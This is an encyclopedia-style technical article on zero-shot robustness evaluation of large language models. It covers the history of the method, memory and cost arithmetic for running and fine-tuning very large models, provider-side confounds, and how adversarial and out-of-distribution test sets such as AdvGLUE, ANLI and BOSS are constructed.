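# Zero-shot robustness evaluation of large language models

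## What zero-shot robustness evaluation is and where it came from

Zero-shot robustness evaluation tests how well large AI models, mostly language models, handle altered, hostile or unfamiliar inputs. The tester gives these inputs to a model exactly as its developer released it and scores the answers. Nobody trains the model on the task beforehand. The method spread in the early 2020s, when the largest models came to require more money and hardware than most testers had.

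Zero-shot robustness evaluation tests whether a language model still answers correctly when its input changes. For example, an evaluator might ask a model whether a film review that calls a director "a very original artist in his medium" is positive or negative, then ask again with "original" misspelt as "oriignal", and then ask about a shopper's comment on a pressure cooker. A person would have little trouble with any of these. If the model gets only the first one right, the cause is the changed input or the randomness with which many models pick their words, because the model itself stayed the same. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave the method its name, used this misspelt sentence along with product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart.

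Large language models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people then use for many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that make up the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on data for a particular task. Inference is running the trained model on input text, called the prompt, to get an answer, and it does not change the weights.

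The terms for the settings in between come largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The paper orders the settings by how much task data each one needs. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot use puts worked examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3 because no more would fit, and does not update the model's weights. One-shot use allows one example, and zero-shot use allows none, so a zero-shot prompt contains only a plain-language instruction and the item to work on.

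Some earlier researchers had used "zero-shot" for any use of a model without weight updates, even when the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues limited the term to prompts without examples to avoid confusion. They also warned that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard". For example, someone who asks for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash has not said what columns the table should have. In a robustness test, a model may therefore answer wrongly because it misunderstood the expected format rather than because of a typo in the prompt.

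### Three properties under one name

Researchers use the word robustness for several properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs that someone deliberately wrote or altered to make it fail, but whose correct answer is still clear to people. Wang and colleagues give the example of a malicious user who adds noise to a fake-news article so that a detector misses it.

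Robustness to distribution shift concerns how a model performs when it receives data unlike the data it was trained on or first evaluated on, with no opponent involved. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) describe two sets of reading questions, one built on Wikipedia articles and the other on Amazon product reviews. Because nobody has tampered with either set, they regard such shifts as closer than synthetic edits to the problems that arise in ordinary use.

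A model is robust to rewording if it gives equivalent answers when the same instruction is phrased differently, as in "Is this review positive or negative?" and "Did the reviewer like the product?" Both answers can be wrong even when they agree, so accuracy has to be checked separately.

In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) count seven dimensions of robustness, including fairness under hostile prompts, and stress that the dimensions overlap. They treat typos, for example, as both a tool of attack and everyday noise. The string "oriignal" is an attack if someone picked it because it fools models, and noise if a hurried typist produced it. The source of the typos therefore changes what a score means. A company can use the error rate on hand-picked typos to judge how its model fares against an opponent, but it needs the error rate on typical typos to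 learn much about how the model fares with ordinary customers.

### Training first, testing afterwards

Until large models made it impractical, researchers usually studied distribution shift by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a late and thorough example in *GLUE-X*, which builds on GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks. For sentiment, they fine-tuned each model on GLUE's film-review sentences and measured its accuracy on other sentences of the same kind to get the in-distribution score. They then ran the same model, with no more training, on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart to get the out-of-distribution score.

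They repeated this for eight tasks with 15 out-of-distribution datasets and ranked 19 fine-tuned models. Every model got worse, with an average loss of about 20% of the in-distribution score. The best, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Human annotators, who saw instructions and a few in-distribution examples before labelling the unfamiliar data, fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

An advantage of this procedure is that the researchers do the task training themselves, so they know which examples the model learned the task from, and every model gets the same preparation. But it takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), although the largest model in their ranking had 774 million parameters, less than half a percent of GPT-3's. They tested GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 only by putting examples in the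 prompt, and they reported GPT-3's results apart from the main ranking because the method differed. They also noted that the makers of models like ChatGPT do not disclose the training text, so even with more computing power it would be unclear what should count as out-of-distribution for such a model.

### Two objectives that describe training

The older work left its mark on the mathematics. The standard statement of adversarial robustness comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images. For a dataset of $n$ examples it comes to this:

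$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta$ that an attacker may make, for instance changes to an image too small for people to notice. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each input that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over the $n$ examples as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way, and their best one for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried.

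For distribution shift, Wang and colleagues give an average-risk objective:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^{e}}\;\ell[f(x),\,y]$$

The model is now $f$, chosen from a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible models, and $\ell$ is again the loss, here for an input $x$ with label $y$. Each $e$ stands for one distribution the model might be used on, such as film reviews or appliance reviews; $\mathcal{D}^{e}$ is the data from that distribution, and $\mathcal{Q}$ gives the probability of each $e$. The formula averages the model's loss within each distribution, averages those results across distributions, and selects the model with the lowest final average. The formula has no opponent, and good results on some distributions can offset a bad result on another.

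Both objectives begin with "min", so solving either one produces a model. In zero-shot evaluation, the tester takes the model $f$ as the developer released it and only estimates the quantity to the right of the "min".

Even that quantity is hard to get at. Finding the worst permitted change takes a search for every input, and the efficient searches that Mądry and colleagues used need access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues instead ran their models on stored collections of adversarial sentences. If $x'$ is one such stored version of $x$, and a permitted one, then

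$$\ell[f(x'),\,y]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell[f(x+\delta),\,y]$$

because no single member of a set can exceed the maximum over the set. (For text, "$x+\delta$" has to mean an edited sentence, since one cannot literally add a small number to a word.) A stored test therefore gives at best a lower bound on the worst-case loss for those items. A high error rate is bad news about the model, whereas a low one may only mean that the collection missed its weak points. The average over $\mathcal{Q}$ suffers in a similar way. Wang and colleagues had two datasets to stand in for every distribution a model might encounter, and they had picked those two largely because they were recent.

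Neither objective covers rewording. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a broader formula that adds a term for the distance between a model's results on the original and the altered prompt. They label the formula "Eval", but it too begins by minimising over the model's parameters. It therefore still defines robustness as a training goal, even though models are no longer trained before every test.

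### How the training step dropped out

Researchers first became interested in zero-shot models because they expected them to be more robust. Brown and colleagues listed "potential for robustness" among the advantages of zero-shot use. A model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn patterns that hold only in that dataset, such as a word that happens to appear with one label, and fail when those patterns are absent. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, similarly argues that a model should not be able to exploit the quirks of a dataset it was not trained on. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image benchmark, and accuracy on naturally shifted images by up to 75%.

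Awadalla and colleagues extended the question to text, testing more than 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets. Among models with equal scores on the reference dataset, those working zero-shot or from examples in the prompt did better on the other 15 datasets than fully fine-tuned ones. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the best fully fine-tuned model did about as well on the unfamiliar data as the best model working from examples in the prompt, and more than ten percentage points better on the reference data. Its drop was larger mainly because its reference score was higher. For images, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard image models was largely confined to natural shifts and generally did not extend to the other kinds of change in its benchmark.

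In all this work, zero-shot use was one condition among several, and the researchers wanted to know what difference it made. Larger models then began to make the alternatives impractical. In 2022 the BigScience project was designing BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and needed a way to compare designs. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose zero-shot performance on 27 tasks. They were measuring general ability, not robustness, but their reason for leaving out fine-tuning applies to both. They did not expect people to fine-tune the final model, given its size and the difficulty of fine-tuning models above 100 billion parameters. The project could presumably have fine-tuned a few of its trial models, most of which had only 1.3 billion parameters, but the evaluation was meant to match how people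 would use the finished model.

Wang and colleagues brought the practice to robustness and named it "zero-shot robustness evaluation". They justified it by cost, arguing that foundation models were becoming "more expensive and unaffordable to train, or even load". Their example was the largest Flan-T5, an openly available Google model that, with 11 billion parameters, was already too large for most researchers. They conceded that fine-tuning could change their results. Outsiders could not have fine-tuned ChatGPT at all, because it had no programming interface when Wang and colleagues ran their tests in February 2023. They also could not use GLUE-X, because ChatGPT's training data might have contained all of GLUE.

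Researchers test without training because it is affordable and because it matches how people use the model. Le Scao and colleagues combined these reasons in one sentence, and they do go together as long as model size is what keeps users from fine-tuning. But they support different conclusions. Affordability explains why a researcher ran this test instead of a better one, and doesn't show that the result applies to anyone's system. If the test does match how people use the model, it is the right test even for a laboratory that could afford to retrain everything.

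There is some evidence that teams often deploy models without further training. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents (systems in which a model carries out multi-step tasks) to real users. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, and 17 used closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Cost was only one reason. Two teams said the released model already did the job, and others complained that fine-tuned models are brittle because the training has to start over when the provider upgrades the underlying model. The sample is small, drawn partly from the researchers' professional contacts and concentrated in the Americas, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading its figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

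Some providers are also phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

However, only the weights match, not the prompts. In the survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, about half of the deployed agents used system prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but some prompts exceeded 10,000. Teams also refine these prompts by hand over time. A tester who sends the same model a one-line instruction and a misspelt film review is therefore testing the right weights without the instructions that many of these systems use.

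## What it costs to load, run and retrain a very large model

Wang and colleagues based their 2023 argument on the resources needed to train a large model and to load one. By the usual count, training takes eight times as much memory as loading. Companies now also offer both as paid services, priced by the amount of text. Simple arithmetic is enough to check how much of the argument still holds.

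### Memory for loading and running

A computer can run a model quickly only if it holds all the weights in fast memory, normally the memory built into its graphics processors (GPUs). The amount is the number of parameters, $N$, times the number of bytes that each one occupies, $b$:

$$M_{\text{weights}} = N \times b$$

At 16 bits, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the largest Flan-T5, Wang and colleagues' example, needs 22 GB for its 11 billion parameters. A gaming card with 24 GB can just about hold that. Wang and colleagues had at least one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, and admitted that this was not quite the "plain" computer they had described. Anyone with similar hardware could load Flan-T5 without much difficulty. BLOOM, another model in their comparison, was harder to load because its 176 billion parameters take up 352 GB at 16 bits, which requires five A100s.

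Running a model also takes some working memory, which grows with the length of the text. A language model writes one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the software stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token in every layer of the model. In the standard design, with $L$ layers, lists of $d$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, this key-value cache takes

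$$M_{\text{cache}} = 2 \times L \times d \times b \times T$$

For each token it processes, GPT-3 caches two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of its 96 layers. At 16 bits per number, this takes about 4.7 MB per token, or 9.7 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest GPT-3 could read. The model's weights take 350 GB, but the cache for fifty such texts processed at once takes even more. Most robustness tests use items of a sentence or a paragraph, so the weights account for nearly all the memory they need.

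### What training adds

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on training very large models, gives the standard count of the memory needed for full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Training needs a gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed a little. The optimiser uses these gradients to update the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are so small that they would be lost to rounding in 16 bits.

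| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | 11 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 22 GB | 5.6 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 22 GB | 5.6 TB |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 44 GB | 11.2 TB |
| Average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 44 GB | 11.2 TB |
| Average of its square, 32-bit | 4 | 44 GB | 11.2 TB |
| **Total** | **16** | **176 GB** | **44.8 TB** |

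Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the computer keeps while it works out the gradients. According to *SlideDP* (2026), activation memory grows in proportion to the number of layers, their width, the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated the memory needed to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take 3 GB and its full training state 24 GB, and a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens adds roughly 60 GB of activations. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed cuts the 60 GB to 8 GB but requires 33% more computation.

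Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention that depends on the precision of each item. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. *ChunkFT* (2026) counts 18 because it assumes 32-bit gradients, and *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 because it leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total to 7 bytes per parameter by storing Adam's averages in 8 bits and compressing the extra copy of the weights. The total falls to 5 bytes if the software discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. At 5 bytes, Flan-T5 needs 55 GB, which leaves about 25 GB of an 80 GB card for activations. So the kind of GPU that Wang and colleagues could use only to test models in 2023 may now be enough to fine-tune Flan-T5, their example.

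Many researchers still lack even that. Yuan and colleagues cite survey figures for 167 American universities, only two of which had more than one H100 (the successor to the A100) per student on average.

### Kimi K3 and the mixture of experts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the largest Flan-T5, and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total and per-token parameter counts, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that November.

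The gap between 2.8 trillion and 104 billion comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") model every token passes through practically all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks in most of its layers, the experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe the output of such a layer as a weighted sum of the selected experts' results:

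$$\text{output}(x)=\sum_{i\in S(x)} w_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $S(x)$ is the set of experts the router scores highest for it, $E_i$ is the calculation that expert $i$ performs, and $w_i$ is the weight given to its result. K3 has 896 of these experts in a layer and runs only 16 of them for each token. As a result, it does about a twenty-seventh of the computation per token that a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would do.

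Using only 16 of a layer's 896 experts for each token does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts. If the router spread tokens over the experts evenly and at random, the chance that a given expert stays idle through a text of $T$ tokens would be $(1-16/896)^T$. This is about 1% for $T=250$, so a product review of that length would use almost every expert in the layer. Real routers do not choose at random, but a tester can't know in advance which experts a set of inputs will need, so all of them have to be in memory.

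The experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters. The dimensions on the model card imply about 33 million parameters per expert. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, they total about 2.72 trillion parameters.

Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which take half a byte each. At that size the file would be 1.4 TB, but Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured 1,560.94 GB. The 4-bit format, MXFP4, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the experts to about 1,446 GB. A user posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that the file mixes 4-bit and 16-bit weights. If the roughly 57 billion parameters outside the experts are the 16-bit ones, they add 114 GB, and the total is within a gigabyte of Hyperstack's measurement.

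A common type of server, with eight of Nvidia's 192 GB B200 GPUs, has 1,536 GB of memory, which is about 25 GB too little for the model, according to Spheron, another GPU rental company. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, therefore calls for at least sixteen B200s. Eight of the newer B300s, with 2,304 GB in all, are enough, though the developers write that the model "can barely fit". Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more processors for serving many customers efficiently.

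K3 saves working memory on long texts because the cache in 69 of its 93 layers has a fixed size, and only the other 24 layers store something for every token. This lets it handle texts of a million tokens. But according to vLLM's developers, each fixed-size cache takes up about as much memory as one of the other 24 layers uses for a few thousand tokens, so the design saves nothing on a text as short as a film review.

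Full fine-tuning of K3 needs 44.8 TB of memory by the standard count, before activations. That much memory requires 156 B300s, or twenty servers with eight GPUs each. If the FlashOptim method worked at this scale, it would reduce the requirement to 5 bytes per parameter, which would still take seven servers.

### Is it too large to retrain?

On these numbers hardly any university could fully fine-tune K3. However, most people who adapt a large model do not change all of its weights. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each matrix of weights $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

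$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ is a $d_{\text{out}}\times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r\times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 16, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, so only their weights need gradients and Adam's averages. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, has many 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, each with 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 weights, 128 times fewer.

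*ChunkFT* reports that ordinary full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B ran out of memory even with one example at a time. LoRA took 14.2 GB with one example, hardly more than the 16-bit weights alone. With 64 examples at a time it took 64.9 GB, because LoRA does little to reduce the memory that activations use.

LoRA still requires loading the whole model, because the original weights take part in every calculation. In K3, rank-1 corrections to all the matrices of every expert would add about 1.6 billion trainable parameters, which need 26 GB at 16 bytes each, on top of 1,561 GB for the frozen model. LoRA therefore reduces the memory needed to train K3 from that of twenty servers to something closer to what running it requires, but a group that cannot run K3 cannot train it with LoRA either.

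Another option is to use cheaper memory. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200, a GPU with 141 GB, by keeping weights and optimiser data in 1.5 TB of the computer's ordinary memory and sending one layer at a time to the GPU. At their 12 bytes per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model takes 1.44 TB, nearly all of that memory, and K3 would need 33.6 TB.

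Paying a company that has already loaded the model is simpler than loading it oneself. By 2026, several companies offered LoRA training on models of around a trillion parameters. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, supports it for a predecessor of K3 with 1.02 trillion parameters (Fireworks AI, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026) and has announced a private preview for K3 itself (Fireworks AI, *Make Kimi K3 Yours*). Thinking Machines, an American AI company, added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking to its training service in December 2025 (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*).

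The Tinker service charges separate rates per million tokens for reading text, generating text and training (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $5.61 as the highest of the three rates for Inkling, the company's own model with 975 billion parameters, and this appears to be the training rate. At that rate, training on 10,000 labelled examples of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the data, would use 15 million tokens and cost about $84.

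Calling a model "too large to retrain" therefore conflates several obstacles. A university group that wants to fine-tune K3 lacks memory, which it can rent. If it wants to fine-tune a closed model, it lacks the weights, and more hardware won't help. The group can then use only the fine-tuning that the developer sells, and OpenAI, for one, is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. A group with access to a model may also lack suitable data. In the $84 example, labels at ten cents each would cost $1,000, more than the GPUs.

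When the developer keeps the weights and sells no fine-tuning, a zero-shot test still evaluates the model as customers use it. When memory was the only obstacle, as with Flan-T5, there is now much less reason to run only a zero-shot test, because a tester can often train the model on the task and report both the zero-shot and fine-tuned results. Few testers do this with models this large, and even the researchers who train every model before comparing them have stopped at 14 billion parameters.

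LoRA is an imperfect substitute for full fine-tuning, and its results depend on which parts of the model it is applied to. Li and colleagues tested this on three mixture-of-experts models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems and on classifying what users want. With similar numbers of trainable parameters, training only the experts gave an average score of 68.6%, against 61.7% for training only the attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning unrelated to the training, the models lost 10.4 points after attention-only training and 3.3 after expert-only training. Separate rank-1 corrections to each expert's own weights left the MMLU-Pro score slightly higher than before. Two groups that both report fine-tuning with LoRA could therefore be testing quite different models.

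### Renting a model by the token

Most testers never load a large model at all. A provider loads it once, keeps it busy with requests from many customers, and charges each of them for the tokens they use. The cost of a test then depends on how much text goes in and comes out:

$$C = n\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens per request, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the corresponding prices per token. When K3 came out, Moonshot AI charged $3.00 per million input tokens and $15.00 per million output tokens.

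A test of 1,000 items, each in 20 versions, takes 20,000 requests. If the instruction and the item together come to 300 tokens, the input costs $18. Answering with only a five-token label would add $1.50, but K3 always reasons in writing before it answers, and providers usually bill that reasoning as output. At 1,000 output tokens per answer, the output costs $300 and the whole test $318. At 5,000 tokens, the total is $1,518. Since a model may answer the same question differently on another run, a careful tester might run the whole test five times, which would cost five times as much.

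Cost is a poor reason to leave the long instructions that real systems use out of a test. Some deployed systems use prompts of 10,000 tokens, and imitating them would add another 200 million input tokens, which cost $600 at the full rate. But providers can store their processing of opening text that many requests share, and Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for text it has already processed, so the extra cost could be little more than $60.

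Renting the hardware directly is harder to justify for a test of this size. Hyperstack showed how to run K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, so the $318 would pay for about five hours. To break even, the cluster would have to work properly from the first minute and produce 20 million tokens in that time, or roughly 1,100 every second.

At the same rental price of $2 per GPU hour, GLUE-X, which used the older method, would have cost over $20,000 in GPU time, or about $1,000 for each model in its ranking. This is a rough estimate because the GPUs were different.

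### Which model gave the answers?

Testers who download the weights and run them as the developer recommends can be fairly sure they are testing the released model. If they use a compressed copy to save memory, or pay a provider to run the model for them, they have to rely on someone else's choices about how to compress or run it.

Compression stores the weights with fewer bits. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onward and released it in that form. The *Kimi K3* page in the documentation for SGLang, another program for running models, includes a version that Nvidia compressed in its own format. A group called QuantTrio published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which cuts the experts to 2.5 bits per weight, or about 850 GB, and so fits on eight H200s, where the original does not. A laboratory with one such server can test QuantTrio's version, but the result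 would apply to that version rather than to Moonshot's release. Rounding the weights slightly changes all of a model's outputs. A small change is often enough to flip the answer on an adversarial input, so compression could well lower accuracy on those inputs before it noticeably lowers ordinary accuracy.

Hosting companies choose their own settings for a model. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the model with 8-bit weights and a limit of 32,000 tokens, while Moonshot's version accepts a million. The 8-bit weights are probably harmless, since 8 bits are enough to represent a 4-bit number, but the token limit rules out using this service to test K3 on altered documents of 100,000 tokens. Set-up mistakes are more worrying because they can go unnoticed. vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, warns that on certain AMD processors two settings can conflict and "corrupt output without an error".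 A tester might then blame the model for the wrong answers.

Sometimes a different model answers the request. Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, does not answer some requests that conflict with its usage policy, and in Claude Code an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over. When Moonshot AI compared K3 with its competitors in July 2026, this happened on 35% of the tasks in one long coding benchmark, and Moonshot noted that it may have lowered Fable 5's score. On another of Moonshot's coding tests, which includes some security tasks, it happened 13 times in 80 tasks. Robustness tests are especially vulnerable because hostile wording might trigger a policy filter. If the original question then went to one model and the altered question to another, the difference between the two scores would not measure the robustness of either model.

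The software around a model sometimes also affects its performance. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot AI's own agent program and 67.3 in the public leaderboard's. But Moonshot warns that K3's answers may become "highly unstable" in long conversations if the software fails to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

Finally, developers update their models. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, but Moonshot put it through another large round of training and replaced some of its attention layers. The ranking site Agent Arena uses real sessions to estimate how much better or worse than average each model does. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that K3 scored −4.5% and K3.1 Pro +7.9% on the site's measure of how reliably models run computer commands. Moonshot announced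 the change, gave the new version its own name and published both sets of weights, so anyone can still repeat a test of K3. The provider of a closed model could make an equally large change without renaming the model, and outsiders would have no weights to compare.

A tester who pays for access to a model cannot rule out that the provider will update it during the test, but can limit the effect on the results by sending each original item together with its altered versions. An update then affects both about equally, and the tester can compare the results from before and after it. If all the original items are sent on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a difference in robustness.

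## How the test inputs are made

A robustness test needs inputs that are harder or less familiar than usual but still have a known correct answer. Testers can search for inputs that a model gets wrong, take data from an unfamiliar source, or make small changes to existing questions. Each method produces some bad questions, and a tester who misses them will mistake faults in the test for faults in the model.

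### Inputs made to fool a model

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that tested ChatGPT, built AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five GLUE tasks. They ran automatic attacks on labelled sentences, targeting versions of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. A word-level attack typically finds the words that matter most to the model's answer and replaces them with synonyms or typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Sentence-level attacks rephrase the sentence or add something irrelevant. For example, one item asks whether a sentence gives the population of the Dutch Republic. The sentence breaks off just before the number, so the correct answer is no, but when the attack added a random web link to the question, every target model answered yes.

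People wrote about 15% of the 4,978 test items, either directly or by designing templates. In one of these items, Tony and Marilyn were both executives, and Marilyn is now an assistant. The target models failed to recognize that this information gives Tony's profession.

Automatic attacks produce many poor examples, so Wang, Xu and colleagues filtered the results. They kept an example only if it fooled all the target models, and dropped word-level examples in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which was kept if at least four of them agreed on a label and it matched the original.

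About 90% of the examples failed. The automatic stage removed 60–80% of them before anyone had read them, although the paper's abstract attributes the failures to attacks that changed the meaning or misled people as well. Of the examples that people did read, 50–70% failed. So many failed partly because an attack searches for edits that change the model's answer, and an edit that changes the meaning will often do that. If an edit turns a mild compliment into an insult, the model is right to change its answer, but the attack still counts as a success.

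Some labels are still debatable after filtering, so a score of 100% is not a sensible target. Individual crowd workers agreed with the majority label on 85–92% of the filtered items, depending on the task. One debatable item is "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor", which AdvGLUE labels as positive. ChatGPT classified it as negative when Wang and colleagues tested it, and many readers might agree.

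For ANLI, people searched by hand for inputs that a model would get wrong. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each writer a passage and one of these three answers. The writer had to compose a statement that matched the given answer but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. At least two other people then checked each statement that the model got wrong.

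One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, but the model answered "neither".

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger model and asked people to fool that one. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. The three test sets contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples, all of which fooled the model used in their round and passed the human check. A linguist reviewed 500 development examples from each round and found 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

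### Fixed sets and attackers who adapt

AdvGLUE and ANLI are fixed collections. An adaptive attacker would instead try inputs on the model under test, look at its answers and revise the inputs until the model fails. ANLI's writers did this, but only against models from 2019.

The ANLI results show how much scores depend on which model the test items were written to fool. Nie and colleagues selected items for the first test set that BERT got wrong, so BERT scored zero on it, while a RoBERTa model that had seen no ANLI data scored 47.6%. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa scored 71.2% on the first test set but only 20.4% on the third, which people had written to fool RoBERTa. Random guessing would give 33%. BERT, after training on the same two rounds, scored 57.3% on the first set and 33.4% on the third, so the choice of test set determines which of the two models looks more robust.

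Many models share some weaknesses. ELECTRA was not used to build AdvGLUE, yet it did even worse on the benchmark than RoBERTa. But passing a fixed test set only shows that a model can withstand attacks on earlier models. An attacker who adapts to the new model may still break it within minutes.

An adaptive test is feasible to write. In ANLI's third round, writers needed 284 seconds on average for each verified example, so 1,000 examples would take about 79 hours, though a current model would probably take longer to fool. Comparing models is harder because each one faces different questions. Nie and colleagues suggest comparing how often writers fool each model, but this works only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally hard.

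### Data from an unfamiliar source

A test of distribution shift uses existing datasets, so the work lies in choosing them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier researchers had often picked datasets because they were popular, and so ended up with shifts that were too small or too easy. Their own collection, BOSS, covers five tasks and follows three rules:

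- The reference dataset is large and varied.
- The test datasets come from different sources and differ from the reference in content.
- Among the candidates, the researchers prefer those on which a model trained on the reference data does worst.

To compare content, they used a language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the vectors within each dataset and took the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

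$$s(A,B)=\frac{\bar v_A\cdot\bar v_B}{\lVert\bar v_A\rVert\,\lVert\bar v_B\rVert}$$

Similarity scores are multiplied by 100, so a dataset scores 100 against itself. Two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST, scored 84.6 against each other. Researchers often use one as the reference and the other as unfamiliar data, as GLUE-X did.

For sentiment, Yuan, Chen and colleagues chose Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product as the reference. They trained a T5-large model on these reviews and tested it on the other candidate datasets. It scored 90.9 on new Amazon reviews.

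| Test dataset | Content | Similarity to Amazon | Score | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be hard | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
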